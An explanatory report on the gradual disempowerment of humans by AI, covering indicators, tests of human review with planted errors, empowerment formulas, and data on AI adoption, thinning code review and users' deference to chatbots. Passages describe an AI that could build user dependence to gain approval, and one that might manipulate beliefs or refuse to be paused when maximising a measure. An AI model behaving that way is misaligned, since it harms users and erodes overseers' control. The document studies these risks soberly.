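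The best reply for defenders of the gradual models is that people need leverage to resist, and they are losing it. Limits on AI would help, but Kulveit and colleagues expect most of them to be stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. If *Policy myopia* is right about lost skills, people would also become worse at understanding and challenging the decisions they opposed. Defenders can therefore accept that people will fight back, while predicting that they will gain less each time.

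An index of human influence might start at 100 and fall by 10 points before each of five major waves of protest. If people win back 8 points after the first wave, 6 after the second, 4 after the third, 2 after the fourth and none after the fifth, the index stands at 98, 94, 88, 80 and then 70. Anyone who looked only at the first protest would see a near-complete recovery. The decline becomes clear when we compare the recoveries, which shrink each time, so that the index falls by 6 points over the first two rounds and by 18 over the last two.

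This reply is weaker if people act early. A union has the most leverage while employers still need its members, and it could use that leverage to win limits on delegation, which would help it stay influential for longer. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, so the disagreement is largely about whether enough people will organise before they lose their leverage. Neither side has evidence that settles this. A single successful protest wouldn't settle it, but a long series of them would be informative if the gains kept shrinking or if they lasted.

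The table compares what observers should expect under each account.

| Model | Expected incidents | Expected trends | What an incident would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked drift | Ordinary accidents, unconnected to the loss | Delegation rises while influence and leverage fall | Very little |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Many small disruptions, then a trigger | Resilience falls, with partial recoveries | More damage, and possibly a collapse if resilience is already low |
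| Correlated automation failure | Occasional serious failures, perhaps few medium-sized ones, then many at once | Dependence on automation rises | A chance to act, if society can still recover |
| Ignored orders | Rare discoveries, when someone tests their control | Real control weakens while formal authority stays the same | People had already lost control |
| Branching futures | Strikes, revolts and bans as well as AI failures | Countries diverge, and trends may reverse or jump | The trend may be about to change |

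## Which trends do the models predict, and how could they be measured?

Economists can look up workers' share of national income, but no comparable figure exists for human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could fill part of the gap. They concede that this is hard, partly because for many institutions we have no outside standard for judging how well they serve people.

### What to count

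For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP) separately from labour and capital. Ordinary accounts don't do this. If the furniture maker replaces her bookkeepers with an AI subscription, her payments are counted as wages and profits at the AI company, and the totals don't show that software did the work. They would also track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that use a lot of AI and those that rely on people.

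"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking cultural change by how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how many people have personal relationships with AI systems, and how deep those relationships are. For politics, it suggests measuring the complexity of legislation (a stand-in for whether people can understand it), AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security forces, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

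The table groups these measures by whether they track delegation, influence or leverage. It adds citizens' share of tax revenue, which matters in their account of the state. The last column is an inference from their argument.

| Indicator | What it measures | Predicted direction | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Delegation | Up | It stays small even where AI is cheaper and as good |
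| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Delegation | Up | Firms that keep people in charge grow just as fast |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Delegation | Up | Firms keep checking, and lose nothing by it |
| Workers' share of income | Leverage | Down | It holds steady as AI takes over most tasks |
| AI's share of widely consumed content | Delegation | Up | Audiences keep choosing human work at similar prices |
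| Depth of human-AI relationships | Delegation of companionship | Up | People keep AI companions at the margins of their lives |
| Complexity of legislation | Influence, indirectly | Up | Citizens can still explain and challenge laws unaided |
| AI's role in law and policy | Delegation | Up | Officials still overrule it, and their decisions stick |
| AI's role in security forces | Delegation, and the leverage of those who could refuse orders | Delegation up, leverage down | Governments still depend on human officers |
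| Citizens' share of tax revenue | Leverage | Down | It holds steady as AI profits grow |
| Effect of votes and protest on policy | Influence | Down | Policy follows them as closely as before |

Most of these indicators measure delegation, and only the last measures influence at all directly. Even that one could mislead, because if AI-written media shaped what voters wanted, policy could follow their votes perfectly while voters had less and less influence over it.

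Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how a change in one part of society affects the others, which they call interaction effects. They suggest looking at AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where money turns into political power. Researchers could, for example, check whether industries that automate early later spend more on lobbying, and whether the rules on automation in those industries then loosen. If AI profits grew for years without buying any political influence, the claim that misalignment spreads from the economy to the state would look weaker.

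No single row would refute the whole model. The strongest evidence against it would be a large rise in delegation with no change in leverage or influence, though its defenders could still reply that delegation hadn't gone far enough yet. Comparing industries would help, because some will automate long before others. Suppose AI did most of the work in insurance but little in construction, and insurance workers had kept their share of income and could still win a strike. That would be hard to reconcile with the model, but it would have to last more than a few years, since wages may rise before they fall.

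### Why adoption figures are not enough

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If every programmer used AI to write all their code, adoption would be 100%, but the programmers might be building what they wanted, and faster. Many people would consider this good news. Kulveit and colleagues list the same problem among their open research questions.

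Adoption figures don't measure whether AI-written text expresses the user's view. In an example from *Who's in Charge?*, a woman cares about a local forest that a developer wants to clear. She is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the authorities. If the comment expresses her view, AI has helped her influence the decision, but if it doesn't, she has sent the authorities an opinion she doesn't hold. A survey would record one AI-written comment in either case.

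Lost skills are similarly ambiguous. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count this as disempowerment, because satellite navigation gets them where they want to go. On its definition, losing a skill matters when people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. But losing a skill can also give others leverage. A sailor who can't navigate without satellites depends on whoever runs them, even if the satellites have never failed.

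To supplement adoption figures, the post suggests that researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or ask them whether they feel disempowered. Interviews could show why the furniture maker stopped reading the recommendations. But people may like what disempowers them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that a user might come to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or let the AI make personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of this received more approval than average. Some users, though, expressed regret after sending messages the AI had written, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". People might therefore answer a survey differently a minute after a conversation than a month after it.

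Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results. Researchers could measure predictability by asking managers every year to predict the system's decisions on a hundred cases. The results would need careful interpretation, because predicting a decision is different from controlling it. A prisoner can predict exactly when the guard will lock the door, though he has no control over it, and a patient who can't predict her doctor's diagnosis may still be the one who decides on the treatment.

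### Planting errors to test human review

The post's most practical idea is to send human reviewers AI decisions that they should reject and see whether they do. This would reveal whether reviewers simply approve whatever the system proposes.

Suppose AI drafts the decisions at a benefits office and staff approve or reject them. Once a year, researchers add 200 wrong drafts and withdraw them before they affect anyone. If staff catch 160 in the first year and 60 five years later, the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, even if the office had no incidents. Researchers would also have to count how many correct drafts the staff rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200.

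The test could also help to interpret an indicator proposed in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, which is how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. The paper treats a falling rate as a sign that people are losing the capacity to object. But people would also object less if the recommendations had improved. Planted errors can distinguish these explanations because the researchers decide how many to plant. If challenges fall while staff still catch 80% of the planted errors, the system has probably improved. If staff also catch fewer of the planted errors, they have probably stopped checking.

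A low catch rate may mean that the errors are hard to find rather than that reviewers are careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants missed small but important errors when they used an existing display of the agent's steps. With a new display they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Testing whether reviewers catch errors is therefore a better measure of oversight than asking how confident they are.

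It would help to know how hard the reviewers tried. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted single wrong figures in short financial briefs, such as a number with two digits swapped or one that belonged to another company, and counted how many lines the reviewer looked up in the original accounts. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results aren't direct evidence about people, but the benefits office could borrow the method by recording whether staff opened a claimant's file before approving a decision. Three company names in the experiment contained an invisible formatting character that made lookups fail, and a fault like that could make a diligent reviewer look like a poor one.

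The choice of errors matters too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. If people also find omissions harder to spot, a test made up of wrong figures would overstate how well they catch errors. That would matter for gradual disempowerment, because a system can steer the furniture maker without telling her anything false, by never mentioning a supplier she would have preferred.

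Companies could also study real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record whether people reviewed a piece of AI-generated work, how much AI helped them review it, what defects it had and how long these took to find. Studying real defects avoids the problem with artificial ones, but the records can include only defects that somebody eventually notices.

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that staff may spot an error and still do nothing because they fear legal liability, or that their organisation may respond too slowly. A test with planted errors would then show that people notice problems, but not that they can change the outcome. A better test would follow each rejected draft to see whether the final decision changed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or uses controlled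 studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, so researchers don't know what catch rate is normal in an ordinary office and have little to compare the results with.

### Influence as a formula

Researchers have also tried to define influence mathematically. One approach calls it empowerment, and measures how much a person's actions tell us about what happens afterwards:

E = I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is what the person does over the next few steps, and S′ is the situation at the end of them. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

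Suppose a woman in a hallway chooses equally often among four doors, each of which leads to a different room. If we know which door she chose, we know which room she is in, so her actions carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the outcome. If two doors lead to one room and two lead to another, her actions carry 1 bit. If all four lead to the same room, they carry 0 bits, because she has no influence over where she ends up, however comfortable that room may be.

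*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to study bystanders in small simulated grid worlds. An AI assistant moved boxes to help one agent, the user, while another agent, the bystander, pursued its own goals nearby. The researchers trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

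An everyday equivalent is a manager whose AI assistant reserves all the best meeting rooms. She would correctly report in a survey that AI had made her more effective, but a measure based only on users would miss that her colleagues found it harder to arrange their own work. The rate of disempowerment also varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout of the world stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. If real workplaces are similar, we couldn't infer how much influence people had lost from the number of AI assistants or their ability.

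Empowerment can also be high when a person has no useful control. In the forum post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Each button does something different, so the person's actions would carry a great deal of information about what happens next, but the person couldn't use the remote to get anything they wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an alternative based on people's ability to attain goals. It also gives a reason for caution about making any such measure a target: an AI that tried to maximise this one might manipulate what people believe or refuse to let them pause it.

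### An index of what people lose by taking advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes an index for AI that can only give advice. It compares what a person could have achieved alone with what they can expect after following the AI's advice for some time:

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is the value the person could have attained at the start without the AI. V(t) is the value they can attain from time t onwards as they respond to its advice. The index measures both by the goals the person had at the start. E is the average over the ways events might unfold.

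The index adds two losses and subtracts a gain. In an invented example, a man could have achieved 100 points alone. After a year of an AI's advice, he has made choices he can't undo, so even without the AI he could now achieve only 80, a loss of 20. He has also fallen into the habit of following the AI, so if it gave him the worst possible advice he could be sure of only 50, a further loss of 30. Its advice is in fact fairly good, and he can expect 65, a gain of 15 over the worst case. His score is 20 + 30 − 15 = 35, which is also 100 − 65. If he could expect more than 100 with the AI, his score would be negative.

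People who rely on an AI adviser would lose power even if it acted in their interests. Oberman measures power by what people can guarantee no matter what the AI does. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will.

Oberman's model also shows how reliance could grow without any single message being objectionable. Suppose an AI is rewarded when its user approves of an answer, and users who rely on it approve more readily. In each round, the AI can give the best available answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more dependent. The second answer loses some approval now but gains more later. In Oberman's worked example, the gain outweighs the loss only in long relationships. An AI whose memory resets after 15 rounds does best by never building dependence, but with 16 rounds, building dependence brings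 more reward overall.

A safety check at launch wouldn't catch this, because it measures how much the user relies on the AI on the first day, and later conversations change that reliance. Someone would have to measure reliance repeatedly, for example by asking people to write down their own choice before they see the AI's advice and counting how often they abandon it. But this count would mix deference with learning, because people sometimes change their minds when the advice teaches them something. Oberman's model leaves out this kind of response.

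The index omits two other losses: people's goals may drift under the AI's influence, and their skills may decline through disuse. The index also covers only one person's relationship with one adviser.

### What stands in the way of a national statistic

To calculate empowerment, a researcher has to list the actions a person could take and the situations that could result. Researchers can do this for an agent in a small grid, but not for a voter. Yang and colleagues note that exact calculation becomes unmanageable even in complicated simulations, so researchers use approximations.

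Each formula also needs a comparison with a world in which the AI is absent or behaves differently. Yang and colleagues can get one by rerunning their simulation with another assistant, but a statistical office can't do this for a country, and once nearly everyone uses AI, few people will be left to compare with. Offices could record people's unaided performance now, while many still work without AI, but this baseline would become less useful as jobs changed.

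Oberman's index requires knowing what people wanted at the start. One person might value money and another free time, so an office would have to choose what to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 for no meaningful human agency to 1 for strong human influence, but offer it only as conceptual shorthand. They say deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, involves moral judgment. Their scale also doesn't show how influence is distributed. A national score of 0.6 could mean that everyone had 0.6, or that half the population had 1 and the other half 0.2.

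Adding up individual scores would also be misleading because much of politics consists of influencing other people, and one person's gain may be another's loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves people's power over one another for future work. Development economists faced a related problem. In *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) argued that empowerment depends on relationships that differ from country to country, so researchers should choose the variables locally. Local variables may work for tracking one country over time, but they make it hard to compare countries, which researchers would need to do if countries follow different paths.

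Even delegation is hard to count consistently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that people and AI often produce work together, so organisations may need systems that label which parts came from AI. If a country began counting lightly edited AI text as human-made partway through a data series, its recorded AI share would fall even if people worked as before.

A single official index of human influence is unlikely to appear soon, and a set of separate series would be more realistic. National accounts and tax records can show people's leverage, surveys can show delegation to AI, and tests in a fixed sample of courts, firms and public offices can give some idea of influence. The tests would cost the most, but without them we could track the other series for years and not know whether people could still overrule the systems they used.

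### Are the published erosion rates reliable?

*Policy myopia* is unusual in giving numbers for how fast people lose the capacity to make decisions themselves. In its model, an institution that delegates all its decisions loses 8% of its remaining capacity a year, and another 9% if its staff never use their skills. With a combined loss of 17% a year, it would have about 16% of its original capacity left after a decade. The paper concludes that recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years.

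The paper cites studies of organisations, skills and AI oversight to support these rates, but several of the references don't seem to match the claims. It cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues for the finding that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, but the article's title, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", suggests a different subject and almost the opposite conclusion. It cites Leggett's *Feeding the beast* as a study of organisational succession that found a 10–15% loss at each change of role. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same work as an argument that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. Another source for the 8% rate is a 1989 book that supposedly tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

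The units also differ, with some figures given as losses per year and others per month, per task cycle or per change of role. The paper treats a reported loss of 10–15% a month in people's ability to correct AI as 10–15% a year. A monthly loss of 10% compounds to about 72% a year, and 15% compounds to about 86%. Elsewhere the paper does this conversion roughly correctly, then calls its own 9% rate conservative compared with the result. But 9% would be far too low if the monthly figures were right and applied to institutions, and if the sources don't contain those figures, they don't support 9% or any other rate.

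The paper also tests the model against US federal spending. It reports that spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. These numbers can't all be right, because if $150 billion were 86% of the total, the federal government would have spent about $174 billion in 2007, and it spent trillions. The percentages may refer only to the two categories the paper compares, prevention and crisis response. In any case, spending doesn't measure skill, and governments delegated very little to AI for most of that period.

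The paper checks its conclusions by varying the rates. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years with the lowest rates and after 8 to 12 with the highest. The paper presents its arrival in every case as support for the conclusions. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only shrink or stay the same. Any institution that keeps delegating will therefore eventually fall below any threshold, whatever the rates. The result follows from the assumption that capacity can't grow, so it isn't evidence that real institutions would be unable to recover.

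The 8% and 9% figures are best treated as illustrations, since the paper acknowledges that its rates are very uncertain and that a proper estimate would need more than thirty years of data from many institutions. Still, it is plausible that people get worse at work they no longer do, and some of the paper's references, such as Levitt and March's review of organisational learning, are on topic.

A real estimate could start with a body like the city council that has AI draw up its budget. Every two years, its staff could draft part of the budget without AI, and outside examiners could mark the draft without knowing which year it came from. After a decade the council would have six scores, counting the one at the start. The scores might fall by 8% a year, hardly fall at all, or rise if the council hired well.

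## What do the available trend data show?

Most of the published data measure delegation, and most of them show it rising. A few studies bear on influence, mainly by recording how closely people check AI's work or whether they defer to its advice. These studies give the structural models some support, but they cover little beyond software development and one company's chatbot. The data on leverage are the weakest, and they don't yet show the broad fall that the models predict.

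### Firms that use AI

The best regular series on delegation comes from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks it sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of businesses with employees said yes. By early October 2026 the figure was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results from the consultancy Kent Applied. That is an average rise of about a third of a percentage point per survey.

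Businesses predicted their own AI use fairly well. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Six months later, between 20.6% and 25.0% were using it.

The latest figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, comes from a reworded question. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the surveys it sent out from October 19. The recorded rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% when the wording changed, but this may mean nothing, because the rate had fallen by 1.4 points in February with no change in wording.

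An earlier rewording mattered much more. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. The furniture maker, whose AI keeps the books, would have answered no to the old question and would answer yes to the new one without having changed anything at her firm. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question, and a chart by the investment company Apollo appeared to show that share declining. Under the new question, Willison's averages for the same group rise from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

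The rate also depends on whether we count firms or people. For example, if one of ten firms employs half the workers and only that firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 50% of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found a similar difference. Around the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

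None of these figures measures how much a firm delegates. A shop that once asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a firm that has automated its purchasing. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its US training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Over two years, the share of users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42%, while the share who used it to write marketing text fell from 74% to 65%. Delegation in this group seems to be moving towards decisions, which matter more for influence than marketing text does. However, these owners aren't typical of small businesses, since they all chose to take the same course.

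If competition selects for firms that delegate more to AI, those firms should grow faster. The survey in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* fits this. Of the small and medium-sized businesses whose revenue grew in 2025, 57% used AI frequently, compared with 29% of those whose revenue stayed about the same. But growing firms also have more work to delegate and more money to spend on software, and PYMNTS acknowledges that the figures don't establish that AI caused the growth.

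### The share of work that AI does

AI companies publish the most striking figures on delegation, which are about their own staff. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic says that its chatbot Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now the limit on how fast the company can work.

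Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If accurate, this change matters more than the one in code, because leading a project involves choosing what to try next. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do such work. An outside group could check the trend by rating a sample of the same projects without knowing which month they came from. Even then, the figure would cover only one company, which is unusually keen to automate its own work.

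The Anthropic Economic Index, a broader series from the same company, classifies conversations with Claude as automation, where Claude does a task directly, or augmentation, where it works on the task with a person. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57% of use in the first edition was augmentation and 43% was automation. Automation moved ahead in an edition later that year. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* adds that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, because companies were building Claude into their own software.

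The split has not moved steadily in one direction since then. In a more recent edition, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, augmentation rose slightly on Claude's website, and experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply hand Claude an instruction. This is slight evidence against a structural model in which people delegate more as they get used to a system. The difference may also arise because people who like working with Claude stay long enough to become experienced.

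A stable split among chat users could still hide a rise in delegation, because people are moving to other products. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared chats with sessions in Claude Code, a tool that can carry out long tasks by itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average when Claude's autonomy was rated from 1 to 5. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. If writers switched from chat to Claude Code, the chat data wouldn't show that they had stopped discussing their drafts.

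The June report also contains evidence that points the other way. Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn in work typical of better-paid occupations as in work typical of the worst-paid ones, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. People remained more involved in the better-paid work, at least in chats. These measures have the same weakness as the research figure, because Claude is both the subject and the judge. Anthropic (2026) explained in its January report that it generates such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

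### What happened to review when output doubled

The most detailed workplace evidence on influence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

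The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed around 90% of pull requests to AI. To estimate AI's contribution to the increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start, and two other statistical methods gave smaller results, one of them not statistically significant. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

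Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left comments on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

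For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. On that scale, if the review percentages refer to roughly the same months, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that a human commented on rose from 39 to about 65. People were examining more code than before, but the amount of unreviewed code grew much faster.

Two common measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before and 85% after, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

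A flat merge rate is little evidence about the quality of review, because it measures how often changes get through and not how carefully anyone looked at them. If staff at the benefits office approved all of the AI's drafts without reading them, the approval rate would be 100%. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after merging. But it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting the change, and growth in other work can lower it. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A team that started with 2 reverts among 100 pull requests would now have 2.8 among 180, so the share would have fallen from 2% to about 1.6% even though the team was undoing more changes.

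He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI's work soon after merging it. In the following two weeks, the developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. Together, these results are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear or code that becomes harder to maintain. They also don't show whether the engineers could still recognise a change they didn't want, which researchers could test directly by planting errors.

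This is close to what a structural model would predict. The company set a target, AI made code faster to write, and the company automated much of the slowest remaining step, all without any system malfunctioning. The company's measure of success captured the increase in output but not the change in who was checking it. However, engineers still chose what to build, and nothing in the study suggests that the company couldn't bring back human review if it accepted slower work. A loss of oversight over less than a year is also far from a permanent loss of influence.

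The decline in review doesn't seem to be specific to AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer between first review and merging. Code across the whole company got less review because there was so much more of it.

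*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a different pattern. Pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, which the paper suggests may be because the agents were doing narrower tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than human ones. A short wait before merging therefore doesn't by itself show that nobody reviewed the code.

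*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more companies, with data from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such signs. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

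A hypothetical team shows how weighting can do this. One developer opens 100 pull requests with AI, and colleagues review 40% of them. Nine others open 10 each, and colleagues review 80% of those. The review rate is about 59% across all pull requests, but 76% when each contributor is weighted equally. Most of the team still works under normal review, but more than half of the pull requests come from the one developer whose work mostly goes unreviewed. The contributor figure better describes ordinary practice, while the pull request figure better measures how much of the product a second person has seen.

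In the same study, review rates were much lower among contributors classed as "fleet operators". Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, which was already lower than that of other contributors. It then fell below 30% in the full data and to a typical 40% among a constant set of active projects. Some of the apparent decline in the full data came from new projects entering it, so researchers need to follow the same projects over time.

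### Conversations in which people defer to AI

Outside the workplace, the largest body of evidence on influence is *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Its authors include two Anthropic researchers and two co-authors of the original paper on gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values.

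"Situationally" limits the claim to how people think and act within their circumstances. A prisoner who sees his position clearly and acts on his own values counts as empowered, but a manipulated millionaire doesn't. The concept is therefore narrower than influence in structural models, since the prisoner can change very little outside his cell.

Researchers can't read a person's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could push someone in one of these directions. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a moderate case involving moral judgments, a user regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user might say that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance. The study also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

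| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

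Although these rates are low, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its rate matched Claude's. The figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

The rate varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. The people who give Claude the most work are therefore not necessarily the most likely to let its judgment replace their own. Someone who asks for a single text message may be letting Claude decide whether to end a marriage, while a programmer may hand over a whole application and still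 know exactly what she wants.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially from around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and then fell.

The rise is hard to interpret because users choose which conversations to rate. Suppose that in one month they rate 1,000 conversations, of which 600 are complaints about simple mistakes and 40, or 4%, have disempowerment potential. If Claude improves and the complaints fall to 200, the total falls to 600, and the same 40 conversations make up 6.7% of it. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. A change of topic can't fully explain the rise, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, but the researchers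 couldn't identify the cause. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, which suggests that the releases didn't fully explain it.

Users' high approval of such conversations depended on what happened afterwards. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often citing regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. People who still believe something false have no reason to complain about the conversation that led them to it.

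If companies trained AI on such ratings, they might teach it to encourage deference, much as Oberman's model suggests. The study tested this with a preference model, software used in training chatbots to predict which answers people will like. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, then selected the ones the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so this kind of training doesn't seem to push strongly towards dependence or protect against it.

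The study connects its findings to gradual disempowerment through competition. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If people in those teams defer to AI in ways that don't reflect their values, and the teams still win because they are faster or cheaper, important work could drift away from what humans want while humans are still nominally doing it. The study doesn't test this. Most of its worrying cases are about private life, and it doesn't compare what teams produce with what people would have produced alone. It also describes the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural than anything it measured.

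### Jobs and bargaining power

No regular series records workers' leverage. Researchers mostly have to infer it from jobs and pay, and so far these give a mixed picture.

In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. This is evidence against widespread displacement among these firms, but not against a loss of leverage. If the furniture maker had kept her bookkeepers, she would have reported no change, even though they had lost their leverage.

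Workers' share of national income is a closer measure of what the models predict, because it falls if employers can pay less for the same work. In the United States it has drifted down since about 2000, so the decline began long before companies could delegate much to language models. A further fall would be consistent with the structural models, but the causes of the earlier decline, which may include trade or weaker unions, could also explain it. The measured level depends partly on how statisticians choose to divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit.

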